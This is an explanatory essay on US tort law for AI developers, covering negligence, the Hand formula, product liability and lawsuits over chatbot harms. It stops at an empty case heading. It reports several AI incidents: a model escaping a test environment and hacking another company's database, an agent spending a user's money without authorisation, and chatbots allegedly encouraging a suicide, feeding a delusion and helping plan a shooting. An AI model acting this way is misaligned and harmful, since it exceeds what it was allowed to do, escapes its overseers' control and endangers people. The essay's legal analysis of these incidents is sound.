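# Tort liability for AI developers: routine harms and catastrophic risk

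## How tort law is meant to make AI developers careful

Tort law lets someone who suffers a wrongful injury sue whoever caused it, usually for money. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Tort law covers car accidents, medical malpractice, defamation and injuries from defective products. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed its main principles, case by case.

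Tort law covers harmful conduct in general, so it applies to new technologies before legislatures write rules for them. It already applies to AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train and release AI models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan expects it to remain the main law on the risks of advanced AI until governments adopt fuller regulation. How well it can limit those risks depends on how lawsuits over past injuries influence a company's decisions about future ones.

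### What a plaintiff has to prove

The injured person (the plaintiff) brings a tort suit, or their family or estate does if they have died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) contrasts this with criminal law, where the state prosecutes. A defendant who loses a tort suit pays money instead of serving a sentence. The usual award is compensatory damages, which make up for the actual loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a building and may owe the owner $3,000. Awards can also cover losses with no market price, such as pain and suffering.

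The plaintiff need not be a customer. An article in Lawfare explains that the duty to take reasonable care does not come from a contract, and that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Ramakrishnan cites a complaint against OpenAI in which the victim was not the chatbot's user. Her son, who was, killed her after the chatbot had allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring to kill him.

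There can also be more than one defendant. One company may build a model, a second adapt it to a particular task and a third sell the result. Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil says in a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*) that the victim might be able to sue all three. In some states the victim can then collect the whole award from any one of the defendants, which has to recover the others' shares from them.

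Most accident suits rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff ordinarily has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a motorist looks at a phone and runs over a pedestrian. Motorists owe other people on the road a duty of reasonable care, and this one breached it by looking at the phone. The pedestrian's broken leg is recognised damage, but courts are more reluctant to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses such as missed revenue. Causation requires both that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two is direct enough, which usually means that the motorist could have foreseen an injury of that sort.

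A suit against an AI developer follows the same pattern. Adam Raine, a teenager, killed himself in what his estate alleges was a response to encouragement from an OpenAI chatbot. The death is the damage, and the alleged encouragement is the causal link. For breach, the complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and so took reasonable steps. In such a case a judge decides what duty the company owed, and a jury decides whether the company breached it. (Two other forms of liability, product liability for defective goods and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, can relieve the plaintiff of proving carelessness.)

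### Compensation and deterrence

Tort law has two main aims. It compensates victims by moving the cost of an injury to the person responsible, and it deters future injuries. For example, other developers would hear of a judgment for Adam Raine's estate over his death, and some might test their next model for longer as a result.

Economists explain deterrence through the idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Weil's AXRP interview gives the standard case, in which OpenAI sells a product, a customer uses it, and a third person gets hurt. The price of the product does not include that person's loss, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. If the company has to pay for the loss, it will spend money to prevent it, just as it spends money to protect its own buildings from fire.

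Liability works best for concentrated harms. A pedestrian hit by a car knows whom to sue. The car's fumes do a very small amount of harm to a great many people, hardly any of whom would find a lawsuit worthwhile, and Weil suggests a tax for harms like that. But Weil sees a large advantage in liability over regulation. Officials who write safety rules have to know which steps make an AI system safe, and Weil thinks not even the leading companies know that yet. A court only has to make the company pay for what went wrong. It is then up to the company, which has most of the expertise, to find good precautions.

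According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some legal theorists see tort law as an expression of moral principles about wrongs and redress, not primarily as a tool for reducing accidents. Ramakrishnan is quite sympathetic to this view but mostly sets it aside for AI. He argues that when a company imposes a risk of biological catastrophe on the public, preventing the catastrophe plausibly matters far more than justice between two litigants.

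### How much care is enough: the Hand formula

No company can remove every risk, so courts need a way to decide how much care is reasonable. The best-known formula comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, two men from a tug readjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge lying at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. The lines gave way, wind and tide carried the barge off with five others, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in its hull. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but it sank because its attendant had left the evening before and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

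The barge's owner wanted full compensation from the companies behind the tug. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless too, and wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

B < P × L.

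Hand did not assign numbers to any of the letters. He concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

A precaution seldom removes a risk entirely, so its cost should be weighed against how much it reduces the expected loss. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and a $2 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would cut the expected loss from $10 million (1% of $1 billion) to $5 million. That $5 million reduction exceeds the safeguard's cost, so a developer who omits it is negligent. If the safeguard cost $7 million, the developer could omit it without negligence, even though $7 million is less than the whole expected loss of $10 million.

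The economist Steven Shavell states the general rule in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). If a company spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h then has probability p(x), the best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. In the example, suppose a second safeguard, for another $4 million, would halve the remaining chance again.

| Spending on care | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
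|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $7 million |
| $6 million | 0.25% | $2.5 million | $8.5 million |

The total is lowest with the first safeguard alone. If courts treat that safeguard as the standard of reasonable care, a selfish developer will spend the $2 million it requires and no more. Spending nothing would leave the developer facing an expected $10 million in damages, while spending more than $2 million would give it no further protection, since it would already be free of liability.

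This assumes that courts can estimate the probabilities and measure the care, and that they think about negligence in these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theorists doubt that "reasonable" just means "worth the money". Jurors do not usually do the calculation. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes and which contains no formula, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

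### Care and activity

In the example, $5 million of expected harm remains after the developer has bought the first safeguard. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays none of it because the developer was careful. If the accident still happens, the victims bear the loss.

This matters because accidents depend on both the level of care, which is how safely someone acts, and the level of activity, which is whether and how much they act. A driver's speed is a matter of care, and the number of trips is a matter of activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that a negligence rule controls care but not activity. Careful drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so they have no reason to consider the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to go out, and some will drive on a whim. In business, the same thing happens through prices. Careful taxi drivers have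 no accident claims to pay, so fares stay low, passengers take more rides than they would if fares covered the cost of accidents, and more pedestrians get hurt.

Let b(z) be the benefit a person gets from engaging in an activity z times. Society does best if the person stops when the benefit of one more round, b′(z), equals x* + p(x*)h, the cost of proper care plus the expected harm that proper care does not prevent. Under negligence, the person continues until b′(z) equals x* alone. In the example, leaving aside any benefits to other people, a developer will release the model if the release is worth more than $2 million to the company, even though the full cost is $7 million.

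Testing, safeguards and security against theft are part of a developer's level of care. The decision to release a powerful model at all seems to be a question of activity, and Weil treats it as one, which would put it beyond the reach of negligence. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He accepts the distinction for a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, since hardly any judge would let a jury call that choice negligent. But releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger can be described as either releasing too much or releasing carelessly, and he finds the second description more natural. Economic analysis does not settle whether release is a matter of care or activity. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, giving up an activity altogether is just another precaution, to be weighed against the benefit lost. Courts take a narrower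 view, and Shavell's explanation is that judges would have trouble finding out how much of an activity took place, and more trouble deciding how much would have been right.

### Routine harms and tail risks

The harms that AI might do vary enormously in size. A routine harm is one of a size that courts handle and companies can pay for, such as a wrongful death, a defamation or a fraud loss. The death of Adam Raine is routine in this sense, which refers to how the legal system can deal with a case, not to how grave it is.

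A tail risk is a small chance of a very large harm, up to human extinction. For example, someone could steal an advanced AI system and use it to speed up the development of a biological weapon (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) also lists cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI among the catastrophes that concern people in the field. There is no public record of a successful biological attack with the help of AI, but the capability has become less remote. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

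A catastrophic risk can be serious even when its probability is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A developer that treated those deaths as its own loss would take great care to avoid the risk. Tort law ordinarily makes developers bear the losses they cause through lawsuits after the harm, but this cannot work for a harm that nobody could survive or pay for.

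### The argument in four premises

Supporters of using tort law to govern AI hope it can still work for both routine and catastrophic harms. Their argument needs four premises. The first two alone support making developers pay for chatbot deaths and fraud losses, but not for pandemics.

1. *Courts can hold developers liable for routine harms.* Under existing US law, according to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The premise requires that victims can win under it, or under some other rule that courts or legislatures adopt, often enough for lawsuits to be a real cost of doing business.

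2. *Expected liability changes what developers do.* The judgment itself comes too late to prevent the injury. What has to influence the company is the expectation of a judgment, at the time when it is deciding how long to test a model or whether to wait for better safety tools. Weil's AXRP interview makes the point that juries do not have to calculate damages precisely for this to work. If their mistakes run in both directions, a company that plans ahead still faces roughly the right bill.

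3. *What developers change also lowers tail risk.* Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) gives a small example. Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user), reportedly spent someone's money without authorisation, and the same failure of safeguards might have allowed much larger losses. A company that repaired the safeguard to avoid small claims would then also have prevented the large ones. The premise extends this reasoning from misspent money to stolen models, weapons and systems that escape human control.

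4. *Courts or insurers can price the remaining tail risk into what developers pay.* Even if companies fully compensated every victim whom they could compensate, they would still have reason to take too much risk, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a forum post by Weil, argues. The price of a catastrophe therefore has to reach the company before the catastrophe does. Weil's proposal is that courts add an amount for it to the damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, add a second channel: developers would have to carry insurance, and insurers would charge the more dangerous ones higher premiums.

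## Negligence: proving that a developer was careless

A person injured by an AI model in the United States could sue on several grounds, but only negligence clearly applies. Product liability requires a product, and according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies to people who use dangerous things, and courts have generally refused to extend it to people who sell them. Vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' torts, requires an employee who has committed a tort, and an AI model is not a legal person. Negligence covers any conduct that creates a foreseeable risk of injury, so a court can apply it without first deciding how to classify an AI model.

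Most legal scholars who have written about AI would still prefer a stricter standard than negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with two amendments. In the magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil agrees that negligence is the only basis for liability clearly available today, but considers it far too narrow.

### Duty, breach and causation for a general-purpose model

American courts start from the general rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a duty to take reasonable care. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, words the duty this way in its Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law published as a guide for courts. Judges can make exceptions for whole categories of cases on public policy grounds. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence, even though they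 can foresee that some customers will drive badly.

Such exceptions matter to AI developers because a general-purpose model can contribute to harm in many ways. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He expects nearly every court to reject a rule that would make the developer liable simply for releasing the model. Under negligence law, a judge who thinks a type of claim would discourage too much useful activity can rule that the defendant owed no duty and dismiss the claim before trial.

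Breach looks difficult to prove for a different reason. A modern model consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which are set by automated training and which no engineer can read like ordinary program code. Some scholars conclude that courts will struggle to resolve technical disputes over what went wrong inside the model. Ramakrishnan thinks they overestimate the problem. In lawsuits over car designs, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the fatality rate of the product line. When an employee has hurt someone, courts look at how the employer trained and supervised its staff, without requiring anyone to explain how the employee's brain works. The equivalent evidence against an AI developer would be its test results, its internal arguments about release and its monitoring of users.

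Causation may be the hardest of the three. The plaintiff has to show that the developer's carelessness, not just the model, caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model then gives someone physically harmful advice. The plaintiff must show that with the tests, the developer would have noticed the problem and then held the model back or added a safeguard. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models will make this difficult, and counts that difficulty as a reason for strict liability.

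Ramakrishnan answers by pointing to what courts have done in other fields. When a company fails to warn of a danger, victims can rarely prove that they would have obeyed a warning, so some courts presume that they would have. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. An older shipping case, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), went further. A ship's crew discovered that a man was missing more than five hours after he was last seen, and the captain chose not to attempt a rescue. Nobody could show that a rescue would have succeeded, but the court made the defendant pay full damages.

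Courts tend to be lenient about causation when the carelessness is plain, so a plaintiff with strong evidence of breach can hope for some help. But Ramakrishnan bases this prediction on cases about drugs, warnings and ships, and AI cases can add another difficulty. The developer may have logs if an attacker used the model through its online service, but if the attacker downloaded a model and ran it privately, the victims may never learn which model it was. Courts met a similar problem with DES, a pregnancy drug that many companies had sold, and let victims collect from the manufacturers according to their market shares. That solution may suit AI less well, because DES was much the same whoever made it, while AI models differ in what they can do and in how well their developers guard them.

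### Stolen models, internal use and open releases

Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that it covers more conduct than product liability. Product liability covers products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially, but a developer can do many dangerous things without selling anything.

A developer can guard its models badly, so that an insider steals the weights and uses them to kill people. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a comparable case, the Florida Supreme Court recognised that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing with it. Weights can also be lost or stolen in transit. OpenAI representatives have carried the weights of one model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. A developer may also lend an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking whether the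 tester can keep it safe.

Developers also run their most capable models inside the company, mainly to speed up their own research. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another company's online database. If an escape like that physically injured people, they would have no product liability claim, because nobody had sold or distributed the model. They could still argue that the developer had been careless in containing the model.

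When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, product liability arguably applies if the developer does so for commercial advantage, but almost certainly does not if it has no commercial motive. Even when a model is on sale, the developer may be careless in ways that do not involve a defect in the model. For example, employees whose job is to watch for criminal users may miss one.

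This breadth matters more for catastrophic risks than for routine harms. A chatbot that harms someone is usually part of a commercial service. But someone could steal a model that can help make a biological weapon, or a model could escape its developer's control, without any customer being involved.

### Benefits to outsiders

Negligence also lets a court count a model's benefits to people other than its developer. The Hand formula implies that a defendant is liable only for risks that were not worth taking, and Ramakrishnan wants courts to include the gains to users and the wider public in that judgment.

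One of his examples is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask have good reasons, but a few will use the answer to harm themselves. Suppose the answers are worth $1 million in total, including $100,000 to the developer, and cause $300,000 of expected harm. Society gains a net $700,000 from them. Under strict liability, the developer would earn $100,000 and pay $300,000, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court with the same figures would find the answers reasonable, and the developer would have no reason to withhold them.

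Shavell and Weil have both replied that the government should reward such benefits separately, through subsidies, and let liability deal with the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work. A general subsidy would not affect the decision about medicine doses, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answers. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to try. Ramakrishnan seems right about decisions this narrow, but a subsidy might be easier to design for a much broader decision, such as whether to release an entire model.

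He admits that negligence can also make developers too cautious, since courts make mistakes and even a successful defence costs money. He suggests that judges screen claims over misuse more strictly than usual and dismiss many of them early. That screening would make it harder for victims of a careless developer to get compensation.

### Two gaps in negligence law

Ramakrishnan finds two places where existing negligence law fails people who ought to win. One is the duty of care. Suppose a careless developer deploys an AI sales agent that lies to a customer and takes their money. A human salesperson who did this would be liable for fraud, and the employer would probably have to pay too. The AI agent cannot be liable for anything. The developer was careless but never meant to deceive anyone, and the duty to take care covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances, so the customer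 has nobody to sue. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". The same happens if a chatbot foreseeably draws a child into sexualised conversations and causes severe distress without physical injury, because the law restricts claims for emotional harm in a similar way.

His solution is to base the duty on the rules that people have to follow. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Courts could also draw on other bodies of law, such as contract and the special duties of trustees and advisers. Alternatively, developers could have a duty to take care that models do not cause financial or emotional harm by violating clear expectations of safety. He thinks the two approaches are compatible.

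The developer would still be liable only if it had been careless. If it tested and supervised the sales agent properly and the agent lied anyway, the customer would recover nothing. Under vicarious liability, by contrast, the developer would be liable for the lie however careful it had been. The borrowed rules also limit the new duty to conduct such as fraud and theft. Courts have long worried that a single careless act can cost many people money, and the duty would not cover most of those losses.

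The other gap is the cost of proving breach. Suppose a chatbot tells a psychotic user that his mother really is plotting to kill him, and he attacks her. Ramakrishnan expects that a plaintiff could find enough evidence of carelessness by searching the company's records and hiring experts, but this takes money and time. A claim with an 80% chance of winning $1 million is worth $800,000 on average. If proving carelessness costs $300,000, the claim is worth only $500,000 to the plaintiff, who will settle for less or perhaps never sue.

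Negligence law has an old doctrine for this problem, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, even if nobody saw what happened. Ramakrishnan would let juries draw the same inference when an AI model has plainly malfunctioned. The plaintiff would still have to prove injury and causation, but the model's behaviour would be enough evidence of carelessness to get her case to the jury. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

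Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan offers several tests: whether the behaviour would be an intentional tort or crime if a human did it, whether it violates society's clear and specific expectations of safety, and whether it contradicts what the developer intended. Courts could also leave the term undefined at first, as they did with "defect" in the early years of product liability. A medical chatbot that invents plainly false information has malfunctioned. If it instead suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, it has not malfunctioned, and the patient's family would have to prove carelessness in the usual way.

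One objection to making carelessness easier to prove is that lawsuits would reveal less. Plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness uncover internal documents, and some research suggests that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the judgment does. Ramakrishnan sees some merit in this objection, but he thinks it is wrong to burden a person who probably deserves to win in order to inform everyone else. He also expects plaintiffs to keep looking for evidence of outrageous conduct, since it can bring larger awards. The suicide suits against OpenAI, which include detailed allegations about hurried safety tests, support that expectation.

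### Weil's objection

Weil doubts that negligence suits would examine the right decision. If a driver runs someone over with an SUV, he points out, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. It does not ask whether the driver needed such a large vehicle, or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether the company took the established precautions but not whether it should have trained or released such a poorly understood system at all.

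Weil gives the example of a user who jailbreaks a model (gets around its safeguards) and uses it to run a huge internet scam. If the developer did the standard safety training and testing before release, Weil thinks a court would be unlikely to hold it liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. The problem is worse when the stakes are higher. A developer might apply every known safeguard to a model that can help build a bioweapon, and those safeguards might still not be good enough. The responsible decision could then be to wait for better ones, but if following best practice is a complete defence, the developer has no legal reason to wait.

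Ramakrishnan rejects this account of the law. He argues that releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger is naturally described as a lack of care, and that courts can condemn an activity as a whole. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the British judge Lord Reid similarly said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot play without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan thinks courts do not find the SUV driver negligent because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. In his view, society has not accepted the release of AI systems whose dangerous behaviour their makers cannot predict, and a developer who used that unpredictability as an excuse would risk punitive damages.

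These precedents show that Weil's rule has exceptions, but not that a plaintiff could easily use them against an AI developer. The standard in *Lance* is a drug too harmful for anybody, which does not describe a general-purpose model with millions of satisfied users. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the developer should have waited some months or released the model to fewer people. Ramakrishnan also reports finding no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, which is the defence one would expect if Weil were right about what courts will ask.

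The dispute also affects the malfunction inference. A falling barrel is evidence of carelessness because barrels seldom fall when people are careful. Weil argues, in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If models fail in such ways even when their developers are careful, a failure is weak evidence that anyone skipped a precaution. Ramakrishnan can then keep the inference only by arguing that releasing the model may itself have been careless, so his second amendment partly depends on his winning this dispute.

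Some scholars suggest holding AI developers to a professional standard of care modelled on medical malpractice. Ramakrishnan cites Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Choi objects that product liability directs attention to the AI system and away from the work of the people who built it. In malpractice cases, courts usually measure a doctor against the accepted practice of the profession, which expert witnesses describe to the jury. A similar standard for developers would give juries a clearer benchmark than "reasonable care", but it would need an accepted practice worth enforcing. In a letter about a California safety bill, which Weil quotes, Anthropic called AI safety a "nascent field" whose best practices are still a matter of original research. As long as that is true, a standard based on professional custom would be especially vulnerable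 to Weil's objection.

### A user's crime: the Florida State University shooting

Negligence is hard to apply to deliberate misuse, because the most direct cause of the harm is someone else's crime. In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and wounded six. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT gave him advice about guns and ammunition, including how well a gun would work at close range, and about the place and time at which he could expect to find the largest number of victims. The authorities also say the chatbot told him that an attack can attract more media attention if children are involved, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan mass shooting*.

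Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed in the Florida State University shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. In August a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions". It has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). As of early December 2026, there appears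 to be no reported ruling on these arguments.

To prove foreseeability, plaintiffs usually have to show only that the defendant could have foreseen harm of the general sort that happened, so their argument can succeed even if OpenAI knew nothing about this particular man, as may well be the case. Joshi says that OpenAI knew, because "it's happened before". The Restatement also provides that a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent precisely because it made such a crime likely. Florida's anthrax decision helps the plaintiffs only somewhat, because anthrax is exceptionally dangerous and few people have any. Questions about guns and about busy times on a campus are ordinary, and a judge might see a chatbot that answers them as more like the car dealer.

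American courts seldom impose a duty to warn others about a third person's plans unless there is a special relationship, such as that between a therapist and a patient. OpenAI therefore has a fairly strong defense if the claim is only that it should have called the police. Its defense is weaker if the claim is that its own product helped the attacker plan, because the general duty of care applies to people who create a risk.

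Weil's objection need not defeat such a suit. The plaintiffs can point to specific precautions, such as training the model to refuse or monitoring conversations for signs of planned violence, and ask why they were missing or failed. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a model gives a suicidal user dangerous information and the developer has not installed readily available monitoring. He thinks courts should perhaps set a high bar for such claims but should not rule them out. If OpenAI proved that it had used every standard safeguard, the suit would probably fail on Weil's account, but Ramakrishnan would still let a jury consider whether releasing the model in that state was reasonable.

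Whether a malfunction inference would help depends on what was said in the conversations. A model that advised a gunman on how to find more victims would have malfunctioned on Ramakrishnan's test, because a person who knowingly did the same would be committing a crime. But it would not be a crime for a person to answer scattered factual questions without seeing their purpose. Causation is also an obstacle, because the gunman might have chosen the same place, time and weapon without any help. Similar disputes are emerging. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a complaint alleging that the chatbot drew up a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband.

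An attack with an AI-assisted biological weapon would raise the same questions on a far larger scale, though some would be easier for the victims. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that a model could help novices in this way, so it could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable. The comparison with anthrax would also be close. A ruling for OpenAI in the Florida litigation would therefore not settle what developers owe the public when a model has much more dangerous abilities, particularly if the judge stresses how ordinary the information was.

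### The American Law Institute's project

Judges who face these questions may eventually get guidance from the American Law Institute, which announced a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. The project is to set out principles for courts, legislatures and regulators. Its two reporters, the scholars who do the drafting, are Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University. Geistfeld explained at the time that the Institute chose principles over a Restatement because there were not yet enough court decisions on AI to restate. Neither form binds a court. The project is still under way, and the Institute's page about it lists no completed draft or vote.

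The project covers physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage, including harm from shootings and, in principle, pandemics. Other Institute projects cover defamation, privacy and copyright. The project does not currently cover a customer cheated by an AI sales agent or a child whom a chatbot distresses without physical injury, although the Institute says it may later consider a broader approach. For now, the project can take up Ramakrishnan's malfunction inference but not the new duties he proposes for financial and emotional harm.

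## Product liability and the chatbot lawsuits

Product liability law makes commercial sellers answer for harm from defective products. A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot was defective may not have to prove that anyone at the developer was careless, as a negligence claim requires. Families who sue over chatbots often plead both product liability and negligence, and their suits are the best evidence so far on whether courts will make AI developers pay for routine harms.

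### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its blueprint. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. A product has a design defect if the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous, so every copy has the same fault. Failure to warn means the seller did not tell users about a danger that was not obvious.

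Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, so a manufacturer is liable even if its inspections were faultless. This rule probably matters little for AI, because copies of a model are identical and a bad copy hardly ever hurts anyone. The complaints against chatbot companies allege defective design and inadequate warnings.

Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Parents presumably do not expect a chatbot app rated for twelve-year-olds to engage their child in sexual role play. The other test compares the risks of the design with its benefits. The strictest version of this test, which the American Law Institute endorsed in 1998, requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger and kept the useful features.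 For a chatbot, that might be a design that stops a role play when the user mentions suicide. According to Sharkey, this requirement has not spread widely, but most courts do weigh risks against benefits in some form.

California's version of the second test is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under the standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the plaintiff has to prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost. These factors are almost the same as those in the Hand formula, and Ramakrishnan regards this part of product liability as close to negligence in content. The plaintiff's main advantage is that the company bears the burden of proof on whether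 the benefits outweigh the risks.

Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether juries should focus on the product. Sharkey thinks they should, because a developer's internal practices are often opaque and its product is easier to examine. Ramakrishnan worries that jurors who focus on the finished model will neglect how the company tested and secured it. He also objects that product liability gives special weight to consumers' interests, when an AI model can injure people who never used it. Sharkey's view seems stronger when a chatbot harms its own user, since the jury can read the conversations. Ramakrishnan's worry is more serious for large-scale dangers, because preventing them depends heavily on testing and security.

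Product liability also continues after the sale. A seller that learns of a substantial danger may have to warn existing users, so Sharkey argues that a developer must keep monitoring a model after release as well as testing it beforehand. Makers of components can also be liable. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers of equipment such as turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos in parts that other companies added later. By analogy, the developer of a general-purpose model might have to warn about dangers that arise when another company builds an app on it.

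### Whether a chatbot is a product

These rules apply only to products. The traditional definition covers tangible goods distributed commercially and a few things that are similar enough, such as electricity. Service providers, such as doctors and architects, are liable only if they were careless. Software is hard to classify as either a product or a service.

Information is even harder to classify as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia, and they sued its publisher. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished earlier cases about aeronautical charts, which it likened to physical tools. Sharkey notes that an AI system has already misidentified a poisonous mushroom and put someone in hospital, and it is unclear whether its answer is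 more like the book or the chart.

Courts disagree about whether apps are products. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms are not, partly because each user has a different experience of them, but let the negligence claims proceed. That same year, a federal judge in California considered the platforms' features one at a time and treated several as products. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that the ride-hailing app Lyft is a product.

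Sharkey wants courts to ask whether the reasons for product liability apply to software, rather than whether software is tangible. A company that distributes the same software to millions of people can test it centrally and spread the cost of injuries across its customers. Under this approach, ChatGPT would be a product, while a model retrained on a single law firm's files might be a service. One difficulty is that a chatbot writes a different answer for every user, the feature that led the California state judge to reject the claims against social media. But the safety training behind the answers, which plaintiffs usually say was defective, is largely the same for everyone. Congress could also settle the matter by statute, as the proposed AI LEAD Act would.

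### Section 230 and free speech

Two federal defences can defeat a claim even if a chatbot is a product. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. It is the main reason people usually cannot sue a social media company over a user's post. The defence fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answer. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected it for chatbots, although the best-known chatbot ruling was based on other issues.

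The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. It limits tort suits as well as censorship, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power to penalise it. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the argument that the company behind Character.AI made in the first major chatbot case. The company said courts have consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech by media and technology companies, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. If judges accepted this argument in full, it could also protect the developer of a chatbot that gave someone instructions for a weapon.

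### Garcia v. Character Technologies

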